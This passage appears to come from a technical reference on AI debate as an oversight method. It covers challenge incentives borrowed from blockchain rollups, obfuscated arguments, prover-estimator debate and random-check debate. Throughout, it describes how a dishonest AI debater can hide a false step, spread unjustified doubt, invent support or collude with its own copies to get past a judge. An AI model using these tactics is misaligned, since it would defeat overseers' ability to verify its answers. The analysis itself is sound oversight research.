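With *D* = 100, *α* = 0.9, *μ* = 2 and nine bidders, the proposer loses 10.4 on average. The winning bidder gains only 0.2, before the cost of taking part, and each bidder has a one-in-nine chance of winning. *Hollow Victory* earlier describes the auction as raising the proposer's cost, which contradicts this formula, because the proposer loses less as the number of bidders increases.

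Lee proposes holding the reward until every dispute about the result has ended, so that finishing first no longer matters. But an attacker could still watch for challenges and file its own alongside them to claim part of the reward. Another proposal has challengers commit to their decisions in secret and reveal them together, which prevents copying but requires extra transactions.

Arbitrum's 1% bounty largely avoids the problem, because a cheater that wins the whole bounty still loses 99% of its deposit. But the bounty gives honest parties little reason to keep checking, and Arbitrum relies on people defending their own money in the rollup. As *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out, the system depends on at least one honest party paying attention.

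### Bribes that keep honest moves out

Ethereum records transactions in blocks, and the builder of each block decides what goes in. An attacker can pay builders to leave out an honest party's moves until its clock runs out. Berger and colleagues model this as a contest over *T* blocks, in which the defender needs to get *N* moves recorded. For each block, the defender offers the builder a fee, the attacker sees it and may match it, and whoever wins the block pays their own bid. If the defender has a budget *D*, the attacker can guarantee victory exactly when its own budget is at least

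D(T − N + 1)/N.

The defender's best plan is to offer *D*/*N* each time. The attacker must match that offer in all but *N* − 1 of the blocks, while the defender pays only when a move gets through.

Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, or about 50,400 in a seven-day window. If the defender needs 40 moves, the attacker must have about 1,259 times the defender's budget, compared with about 179 times for a one-day window. Both figures are this reference's own calculations. A longer window therefore protects honest moves but delays every result.

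Rollup designers chose seven days to guard against a different danger, an attacker that controls enough of Ethereum to decide which blocks the network accepts. The Ethereum community expects that it could organise a response within a week. Berger and colleagues also find that the budget an attacker needs grows almost in proportion to the number of builders that could include the defender's move.

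### Why paying only one challenger can fail

In *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) ask when a reward scheme can ensure both that honest challengers don't expect to lose money and that a cheater and its accomplices lose at least a fraction *η* of the cheater's deposit *D*. Their model has *N* possible challengers, fewer than half of whom are accomplices. Successful challengers receive a share *α* of *D*, and the protocol destroys the rest. Each challenger spends up to *c*₁ finding the fraud and up to *c*₂ proving it.

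If only one challenger can win the reward, the outcome depends on how the protocol chooses the winner:

- If the cheater can sell first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because its payment goes back to the cheater. Honest challengers lose what they spent finding the fraud, however large the reward.
- If block builders sell first place, competing challengers bid away almost all of the reward, and what remains may not cover *c*₁.
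- If the protocol picks a winner at random, the reward *αD* must be at least *Nc*₁ + *c*₂, because each challenger has only a 1/*N* chance of winning.

If every successful challenger receives an equal share of the reward, nobody has a reason to pay to be first. The reward must then be at least *N*(*c*₁ + *c*₂). In both the random and the shared scheme, *α* must also be at most (1 − *η*)/*φ*, where *φ* is the fraction of challengers who are the cheater's accomplices. Otherwise, the cheater's side would recover too much of the deposit.

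Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that sharing the reward has a scaling problem when the deposit is fixed, although they present sharing as free of the one that affects random selection. Suppose the deposit is 1,000, finding the fraud costs 2, proving it costs 5, 40% of challengers are accomplices, and the cheater's side should lose at least 80% of the deposit. The reward can then be at most 500. With 20 challengers, sharing requires a reward of 140, which is within the limit. With 100, sharing requires 700, which exceeds the limit, while random selection requires only 205. Sharing removes the incentive to buy first place, but it costs more than random selection because every challenger has to prove the fraud.

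### Replacing the referee with a fallible judge

A rollup's referee can run the disputed step exactly and cheaply, so an honest party that responds in time wins every dispute. In AI debate, the judge sometimes makes mistakes, and a flood of false challenges can then succeed without exhausting anyone. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of disputed steps, its errors are independent, and one lost dispute decides the debate. An honest debater facing 20 false challenges would win all of them only 36% of the time. (The calculations in this subsection are this reference's own.)

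Deposits can still make repeated false challenges unprofitable. If the judge wrongly upholds 5% of false challenges, a debater that keeps making them until one succeeds will fail 19 times on average, so a penalty above 1/19 of the value of a win for each failure would outweigh the win. But if the debater can find steps on which the judge is wrong 40% of the time, it will fail only 1.5 times on average, and the penalty would have to exceed two thirds of a win. A penalty that large could also deter honest challenges, by the threshold formula given earlier. Limiting the number of contested challenges avoids the need for such a large penalty, but an honest debater must then choose which errors to challenge.

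Halving also requires both parties to describe each intermediate state identically. This works for honest programs running the same calculation, which will produce the same hash. But honest debaters halfway through a literature review will word their summaries differently, and a referee comparing hashes would treat any difference in wording as a disagreement. The procedure therefore carries over directly to computer programs and exact calculations, while other arguments need a judge who can recognise equivalent statements. *Refereed Learning*, which studies how a weak verifier could use two competing helpers to check properties of AI models and other black boxes, reports that existing refereed delegation protocols do not appear to apply directly.

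A debater in training also stakes reward instead of money. Deducting reward discourages false challenges only by changing how the model behaves in later debates, so it has no effect after training ends. A model also can't run out of reward the way an attacker runs out of ETH, so deductions alone don't cap the number of challenges it can make. A fixed word allowance for the whole debate would limit challenges more directly. Like a chess clock, it would also make a debater that stalls use up its own allowance. Debate has no direct counterpart to bribing block builders if the developer delivers every message.

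Cheaters can also collect their own fines when copies of one model play both sides. If training rewards the copies' combined score, a penalty transferred from one to the other cancels out, just as Lee's proposer loses nothing when *α* is 1. Destroying the penalty would prevent this but, as noted earlier, would teach the copies to leave doubtful claims unchallenged. Training each copy only on its own score avoids both problems, as long as the copies don't learn to cooperate anyway.

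A developer might also use several AI critics and reward only the first to report a flaw. Since the developer decides whose report counts, no critic can buy first place. But the scaling problem remains. If 20 critics find the same flaw and one receives the reward at random, each can expect only a twentieth of it. If the developer charges critics for computation, the reward must therefore grow with the number of critics to keep the search worthwhile.

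## Asking the challenger for probabilities instead of accusations

Penalizing failed challenges assumes that an honest debater can point to the wrong step. In their human debates at OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that makes this impossible. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but neither knows where, and the argument is too long to check step by step.

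### An error that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which nobody knows how to find efficiently. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. The honest debater has run the test, so it knows at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably say which, it could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and the honest debater never learns which part to challenge.

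Suppose such an argument ends in 64 steps, exactly one of which is false. A debater that challenges a step at random has a 1 in 64 chance of picking the false one. By the earlier threshold formula, even a debater that is otherwise certain to lose should challenge only if the penalty is below 1/63 of a win. Any larger penalty deters a debater that correctly judges the argument to be flawed but can't tell which step is false. (The worked numbers in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

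Removing the penalty does not help the judge either, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a true argument. When the honest debater proves that the primality test works, its opponent can reply that the proof contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees one debater defending a long argument and another claiming that it contains an error but unable to locate it. If the judge checks steps at random, they will all be correct in the true argument and almost all correct in the false one.

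Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring argument to cause trouble. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They worried more about their physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had studied, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest one. Honest arguments were long too. Two that they wrote out less than halfway already had about 30 statements each. The largest disagreement over a single statement was about 100% versus 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

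A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to justify. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy but be unable to explain why to a judge.

The recipe for such arguments is simple. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would support its answer and is about 50% likely to be true, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give an example in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks three statements G, H and J whose truth neither side knows, and makes four claims:

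1. H implies G.
2. If H implies G, then G is true.
3. J implies that G implies F.
4. If J implies that G implies F, then G implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 together yield G, and claims 3 and 4 yield that G implies F, so F follows. Exactly one of the four claims is false, and which one depends on whether G, H and J are true. For instance, claim 1 is false if G is false and H is true. The debater can keep doubling the number of claims. After ten doublings in total, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

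### How prover-estimator debate works

An honest debater faced with the four claims can still accurately say that exactly one is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. Debate rules therefore need a way to reward accurate probabilities, not just choose a winner. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look better 98% of the time. They scored debaters on how accurate their probabilities were, but this did not solve the obfuscation problem.

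*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol based on probabilities. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities and doesn't have to say which step is wrong.

At the start, Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

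1. Alice says whether Bob's probability *p* for the current claim is too low (*A* = 1), about right (*A* = 0) or too high (*A* = −1).
2. Alice splits the claim into *q* subclaims, with a rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Random draws settle each subclaim according to Bob's probabilities. The rule combines the results into *M_D*, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
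5. Alice earns the reward below, and Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new *p*.

The reward in step 5 is

rᵏ · A · (M_D − p).

Here *k* is the number of rounds still to come, and *r* is less than 1, so the stake grows as the debate goes on. The protocol sets *r* = 1/ρ, where ρ measures how delicate Alice's argument is. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the stake is 1/256 at the start, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4.

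In the last round, the judge's ruling on the remaining claim replaces *M_D*, and the stake is 1. Alice must supply the evidence for this ruling without seeing the rest of the debate, much like a copy being cross-examined.

On average, *M_D* equals the probability of the old claim under Bob's new estimates. The reward therefore measures whether his estimates agree from one round to the next. Alice is rewarded for a disagreement only if she named its direction before seeing the new estimates.

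### One round with numbers

Suppose Alice claims, correctly, that there are eight primes up to 20, and Bob gives this a probability of 60%. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into four counts: three primes from 1 to 5, one from 6 to 10, two from 11 to 15 and two from 16 to 20. Her rule is that all four counts must be right.

If Bob accepts all four counts as certain, the claim comes out true. At a stake of 1/64, Alice then earns (1 − 0.6)/64, or about 0.006, for predicting that Bob would contradict himself. Bob can avoid the contradiction by giving each count a 90% chance of being right and adding that at most one is wrong. The claim then comes out true in 60% of draws. Alice gains 0.4/64 in those draws and loses 0.6/64 in the others, so her average gain is zero.

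Now suppose Alice is dishonest and defends F with the four logic claims. Bob gives F a probability of 0. He gives each claim 75% and says that exactly one is false, so F always comes out false and nobody earns anything on F. Alice picks one of the claims and says that 75% is too low. If the judge rules on it next, at the full stake of 1, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 otherwise. This also averages zero, and she can do better only if she knows more than Bob about which claim is false.

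The same method works for any number of subclaims. If one of *q* subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 1/*q* probability of being false. Alice will usually pick a true one, and his estimate for it is off by only 1/*q*. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to at most 1/*q*². Bob only has to say how likely the flaw is to be in each place, whereas under the older rules he had to find it to win.

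### What unjustified doubt costs Bob

Bob can also give 75% to each of four claims that are all true. This is a new form of false disagreement, in which he gives an unjustified low probability instead of making a false accusation. If the judge rules on any claim Alice picks, she gains 0.25 of the stake and Bob loses the same amount. He lost nothing with the same estimates when the argument had a flaw.

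In a longer debate, he can spread his doubt more thinly. Take a true claim that rests on 64 steps, reached by splitting into four three times, where every step must hold. Bob starts at 60% and keeps his estimates consistent until the judge intervenes:

| Stage | Stake | Bob's estimate for the claim at issue | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/256 | 60% | 0.0023 |
| First split | 1/64 | 60% | 0 |
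| Second split | 1/16 | 90% | 0 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 97.5% | 0 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | 99.4% | 0.0063 |

Alice earns about 0.0086 in total. If Bob had given her claim 100% from the start, she would have earned 1/256, or 0.0039. His false doubt saved him 0.0016 in the opening draw but lost him 0.0063 at the end. Giving up the pretence earlier would not have helped, because accepting all four subclaims at the first split would also have lost him 0.4/64, or 0.0063.

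The rising stakes keep Bob from benefiting from false doubt. His error shrinks to a quarter with each split, but the stake quadruples. If every stage had a stake of 1, his false doubt would gain him 0.4 at the start and lose him only 0.0063 at the end.

### Stability

This calculation works because each split has only four subclaims. Suppose each split had 100 subclaims, all of which had to hold, while the stakes still grew by a factor of four. Bob could call the true claim impossible, give each of its subclaims 99%, and then give 99.99% and 99.9999% at the next two levels. Alice would lose the opening reward of 1/256 and earn about a millionth from the judge's ruling. Bob would defeat a true argument even though he rated every subclaim at least 99% likely.

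A condition called stability prevents this. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's marginal probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the combined result is wrong with probability at most ρε. A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability averaged over everything that might happen to the other subclaims. The constant *K* in doubly-efficient debate was similar, but ρ applies to one split at a time.

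For a given split, Bob may spread doubt over all the groups of subclaims whose joint failure would overturn the conclusion, as long as no subclaim receives more than ε in total. The smallest ρ that works for that split is the most doubt he can spread, divided by ε. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* identifies this number with fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory.

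If an argument needs all four of its subclaims to hold, Bob can doubt each one separately, so ρ = 4. If any one of the four would be enough, only their joint failure matters, so ρ = 1. An argument with many subclaims can also have a small ρ. Suppose Alice needs four points and gives four separate proofs of each. She has 16 subclaims, but Bob must doubt all four proofs of a point to undermine it, so ρ is still 4.

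An honest prover can therefore improve her position by adding redundant support. In software review, for example, Alice could supply enough tests that her program still looks correct even if Bob distrusts any single one. Researchers who combine many studies often make a similar check by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds.

But redundancy helps only if the pieces of evidence don't share a weakness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that a judge would have to work out whether the pieces are independent, and leaves open how to do this in general.

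### What the theorems guarantee, and at what price

The completeness theorem covers questions on which Alice can answer every subclaim her argument might lead to, and on which her argument is ρ-stable. If she is honest, her expected payoff on such a question is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. Here *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the payoff is 1/256.

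The soundness theorem does not need stability. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

(share of questions Alice answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With the same numbers, an Alice who is right about 90% of questions can earn at most about 0.0035 plus η, compared with the 0.0039 that an always honest Alice can guarantee herself.

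A further theorem applies this to training, assuming that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. Suppose that each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that η and the debaters' remaining room for improvement are each at most ε times the honest payoff. Alice's error rate is then below 5ε, so with ε = 1% she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. The paper advises developers to approximate this order of play by updating Bob several times for each update of Alice.

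The first drawback of these guarantees is the weak signal. Suppose a dishonest Alice hides one false step among 64 through three successive four-way splits, and Bob estimates probabilities as well as he can. Her payoff averages zero, but she usually gains a little and occasionally loses nearly a whole point. Because of this variation, the standard error of her average payoff after about 1,300 debates is still 1/256, as large as the whole reward for honesty. If every split had 100 essential subclaims, a developer could restore the guarantee by setting ρ to 100, but the honest payoff after three splits would be 1/100,000,000.

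The method also helps little when every step matters. If all *q* subclaims must hold, ρ equals *q*, and the honest payoff shrinks at least as fast as the number of steps grows. The method helps when the argument has redundancy, so that ρ is smaller than *q*. With 16 subclaims per split and ρ = 4, three splits reach 4,096 steps while the honest payoff is 1/256.

Bob's computation grows in proportion to

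q · 2³ᑫ · n · d²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The exponential factor arises because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. For two subclaims, q · 2³ᑫ is 128. For four it is 16,384, and for ten it is about 10.7 billion. A useful η must also be well below the honest payoff. Setting it at a tenth of 1/256 multiplies the cost by another 6.6 million. Developers can therefore use only small splits.

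The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by gradient descent, repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This procedure requires the true answers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that nobody could run it. The proof also lets Bob use Alice's abilities at every step, so it does not cover an Alice with skills that Bob cannot use.

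An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable isn't guaranteed a reward. Bob can defeat her by giving slightly low probabilities, as in the example with 100 subclaims, and the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from an obfuscated false one. The developer loses some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to reward the honest version of a long and fragile argument, which this protocol doesn't provide.

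Finally, soundness holds only on average over questions. Alice could gain by lying about a rare kind of question if this raised her average reward by less than η. A single debate also does not show who was right, because rewards are only loosely related to correctness. A developer could use average rewards to judge whether training has worked, but could not treat a positive reward for Alice as grounds for approving an individual answer. The next section describes *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which uses the same measure of stability in a protocol with guarantees for individual questions.

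### The correction of July 2026

The 2025 preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contained an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper's three original authors, found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

The mistake was in the preprint's definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. The preprint called an argument stable if the conclusion hardly changed when Bob's estimate for each subclaim was off by less than ε, whatever had happened to the earlier subclaims. The corrected definition instead limits the error in each subclaim's marginal probability.

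For example, suppose ten studies are all sound and any one of them would establish the conclusion. If Bob gives each study an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But he could say there is a 10% chance that all ten share the same flaw. Each study still has a 90% marginal probability of being sound, yet the conclusion now has a 10% chance of failing.

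The old definition excluded this pattern of doubt because, once the first study has failed, Bob is certain that the second fails too, and that estimate is off by far more than ε. But the protocol still allowed him to express this doubt, and an honest Alice would have gained little from his extreme estimates because they come up in only one draw in ten.

The correction also changes the size of ρ. The preprint's main theorem set it at 1/2, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. With marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that can fail, because Bob can always make the fatal failures happen together. Errors may now grow by a factor of ρ at each split, and the rising stakes compensate. This lets the theorem cover some arguments the preprint excluded, such as those with four steps that must all hold, but it also makes the payoff for honesty smaller.

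The error affected the guarantee that an honest prover can win, but not soundness, which never depended on stability. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank, and a developer supplying it would now have to consider doubts that affect many subclaims at once, such as a fault shared by every study from one laboratory.

### Training small models under these rules

Guan and Hou tried to train language models as prover and estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended one of the answers. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the judge, deciding each final claim by a majority of several checks.

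Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator was updated after every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. The prover was updated every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Its reward was meant to encourage it to choose subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct answers.

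Neither model improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout, though with somewhat fewer extreme values than without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured drift from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, with rewards near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

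A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that rules can make honesty the best strategy without giving models a signal they can learn it from. In their account, incoherent subclaims led to unreliable verdicts, which trained the estimator poorly, and the estimator's erratic probabilities gave the prover little to learn from.

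The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out simpler ones. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, yet they also list small models, limited hardware and shallow debates among its likely causes. The flat drift measure suggests that the prover hardly changed, which fits poorly with their finding that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

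The experiment also differed from the protocol in ways that matter to the proof. The estimator learned from verdicts on individual subclaims, but in the protocol the judge rules only at the end, and Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's. The rewards Guan and Hou describe include neither the check between successive rounds nor the rising stakes. The prover probably did not know the answers to its own subclaims, so the completeness theorem would not apply. Near-zero reward is also roughly what the soundness theorem predicts for a prover that cannot defend its answers.

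Guan and Hou accept that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. They did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a capable estimator can withstand an obfuscated argument. It is more relevant to the gap in the proof, which shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then holding it fixed while the prover learns. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only after both had learned to play.

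## Replacing chosen challenges with random checks

Prover-estimator debate depends on an estimator that gives good probabilities, and Guan and Hou could not train one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, introduces a protocol in which the second debater, Bob, gives no probabilities and makes no accusations. Alice again defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and a calculation settles whether he is right. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random by a fixed rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

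In the main example, an AI agent called Alice has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose 99 papers have been published on the subject. Alice states whether each one is correct and supports the assumption.

### One run of the debate

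The developer first fixes the rule for combining subclaims (here, a majority vote), the number of levels *d* and a limit *ρ* on sensitivity. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each.
2. The combining rule turns her answers into a conclusion.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive that conclusion is to errors in her answers.
4. If the sensitivity is within the limit, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.

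After *d* levels, the judge rules on the one subclaim that remains. Alice can lose in three ways:

- Her answers do not add up to her claim. For example, she says that most papers support the assumption but marks only 45 of the 99 as supportive.
- Her argument is more sensitive than *ρ* allows.
- The judge disagrees with her answer to the final subclaim.

Bob cannot invent a fault, because he never asserts that a subclaim is false. He can object only about sensitivity, which anyone can recalculate from the combining rule and the answers Alice has already given, so a false objection fails immediately. Even if Bob ignored the draw and picked a subclaim himself, an honest Alice would still win before a judge who rules correctly, because all her answers are true.

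A computer program could therefore do Bob's whole job. It would need no knowledge of the subject, and it could not collude with Alice to stage a disagreement. Alice must commit to her answers before the draw, which she must not be able to predict.

The protocol can still miss dishonesty in how Alice splits a claim into subclaims. The combining rule has to reject any split in which correct answers to the subclaims would not settle the claim, and people must be able to check this easily. If Alice calls a paper "supportive" in a weaker sense than the claim requires, every subclaim may be true while the claim is false, and checking a randomly drawn subclaim would then find no error.

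### Measuring sensitivity

A group of subclaims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the conclusion. The protocol measures stability by fractional block sensitivity, as prover-estimator debate does.

Fractional block sensitivity can be defined using a saboteur who picks one critical group at random each time and reverses the subclaims in it. The saboteur sets the probability of picking each group so that the highest error rate of any subclaim is as low as possible. The fractional block sensitivity is one divided by that rate. For example, if the best plan still makes some subclaim wrong a quarter of the time, the fractional block sensitivity is 4.

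As a linear program, it gives each critical group *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least zero and finds

the maximum of Σ w(B), where for every subclaim the weights of the groups containing it add up to at most 1.

A second linear program gives a weight *t*(*i*) of at least zero to each subclaim *i* instead, and finds

the minimum of Σ t(i), where the subclaims in every critical group have weights adding up to at least 1.

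*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the groups and the second as hitting all of them. The two programs always have the same optimal value. Bob solves the second program and draws each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in the solution.

Suppose Alice marks 66 of the 99 papers as supportive. A majority needs 50, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the second program, with a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all groups of 17 gives the same total in the first program, so neither can be improved. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the figure as 4, using exact fractions of the literature instead of whole papers.

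The table shows how sensitivity changes with the margin and the combining rule. (The worked numbers in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

| Alice's answers | Combining rule | Errors needed to overturn | Sensitivity | Least chance of drawing an error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 yes | Majority | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 yes | Majority | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
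| 60 of 99 yes | Majority | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 50 of 99 yes | Majority | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 99 of 99 yes | All must hold | 1 | 99 | 1% |

With 50 supportive papers, a single error would change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. If an argument needs all 99 of its parts, he would have to check all 99. If *ρ* is 4, Alice needs at least 66 supportive papers, since 65 give a sensitivity of 4.06.

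The weights can differ. Suppose a claim requires one key assumption and at least one of four proofs. The assumption gets a weight of 1 and each proof a weight of 1/4, for a total of 2, so Bob draws the assumption half the time and each proof one time in eight. If the claim is false, either the assumption is false or all four proofs are, so he draws an error at least half the time. Drawing evenly from the five parts would find a false assumption only one time in five.

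### The chance of catching a false answer

Suppose Alice's answer is false but follows from her subclaim answers. Some of those answers must be wrong, because correct ones would have led to the true answer. Correcting the wrong ones changes the conclusion, so together they form a critical group. Every critical group has a total weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims sum to at most ρ, so the draw picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

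Alice then has to defend a false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, she has lost or will lose at the judge's ruling with probability at least

ρ⁻ᵈ.

With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. If Alice has to win every run, 293 independent runs raise that chance to at least 99%, because (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01. The judge makes 293 rulings, while the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims if every claim splits into 99 parts.

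The saving comes entirely from redundancy. In the earlier example, all 64 steps must hold, and three rounds of splitting into four lead to them. There *ρ* is also 4, and one run again has a 1 in 64 chance of finding a single false step. Reading all 64 steps would be less work than 293 runs. If all 99 parts had to hold at each of three levels, 99% certainty would take about 4.5 million runs, several times the size of the tree.

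Other protocols need fewer rulings but more work from the debaters. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one ruling, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 final subclaims. With random checks, Alice answers 297 subclaims per run, or about 87,000 in 293 runs.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to debaters with unlimited computing power. For a computation of *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The judge uses most of those bits to find where to look. The random protocol needs many more rulings because Bob may have no idea where the error is.

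### Honesty on every question

The proof for random checks covers each question separately, whereas the soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Bob also follows the same rule against every opponent.

An honest Alice with the right answer wins every run if she can answer every subclaim and her argument stays within the sensitivity limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. If Bob knew where Alice's error was, he could catch her sooner by choosing to check it, but enough random runs catch her almost every time.

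According to the paper, dominant strategies should make training easier, but it reports no experiments, and the extra reward for honesty could still be small. A dishonest Alice may win 63 runs out of 64, so if each win earns one point, honesty earns her as little as 1/64 of a point more per run. Giving her the point only if she wins 100 runs in a row would raise the difference to 0.79 points, but each training question would then need up to 100 rulings.

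An honest Alice has a different problem if her true conclusion is too sensitive. Suppose only 60 papers really support the assumption and *ρ* is 4. If she reports this accurately, she loses every time, so she has nothing to lose by marking six more papers as supportive. Her conclusion is still true, but each run has at least a 1 in 176 chance of exposing the invented support (1/11 for drawing one of the six papers, then 1/16 over the next two levels). Over 293 runs, the chance of catching her is only guaranteed to be at least about 81%. Honesty about every detail is therefore dominant only when the honest argument passes the sensitivity check. The developer could raise *ρ* to 5.5 to admit the true count, but would then need about 750 runs instead of 293.

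### Why the judge cannot ask far fewer questions

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound. If every split in Alice's tree has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker that must be right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

human judgements. For *ρ* = 4, *d* = 3 and 99% reliability, this is 63. The 293 runs are therefore within a factor of five of the minimum for such a tree.

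To see why, suppose a checker asks only ten questions. However it chooses them, there is some critical group of final subclaims that it has at most a 10 in 64 chance of asking about. If people answered that whole group the other way, the correct conclusion would be reversed. But unless the checker asked about at least one of those subclaims, it would get the same answers as before and reach the same verdict.

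The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob. It assumes that the final questions are all different, since asking one question 99 times would reveal nothing new after the first answer. It also assumes that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking.

This second assumption may be too strict for AI debate. A trained Bob has learned something about how people judge, and may be able to guess better than chance where Alice is wrong. It is an open question whether a protocol can safely use this knowledge. If Bob chose the subclaims, he could also pick ones the judge is likely to get wrong.

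*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows what knowing more about the judge could achieve. It replaces the two debaters with a single prover, which removes false challenges. If the source of answers behaves like a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula, the verifier needs to query it only once. This works for a database converted into such a formula, against provers with limited computing power, but nobody has a similar formula for human judgement.

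Without that structure, Chen and colleagues require that the conclusion still hold if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol then needs a number of queries inversely proportional to that fraction. It also needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can build her tree as the debate proceeds.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The proof treats the judge's final answers as correct by definition. Suppose instead that the judge errs 1% of the time, independently in each run, and that Alice must win all 293 runs. An honest Alice would lose at least one with probability

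1 − 0.99²⁹³ ≈ 95%.

The repeated checks that catch almost every false answer would therefore reject almost every true one as well. (This calculation and the remedies below are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

One remedy is to count Alice's losses instead of rejecting her after the first. An honest Alice loses 1% of runs. A dishonest one loses about 2.5% if her dishonesty is as hard to detect as the theorem allows and the judge is equally likely to err on true and false subclaims. With 1,600 runs and a limit of 26 losses, the developer would reject an honest Alice less than 1% of the time and accept a dishonest one about 1% of the time. If the judge erred 10% of the time, the developer would need about 13,000 runs.

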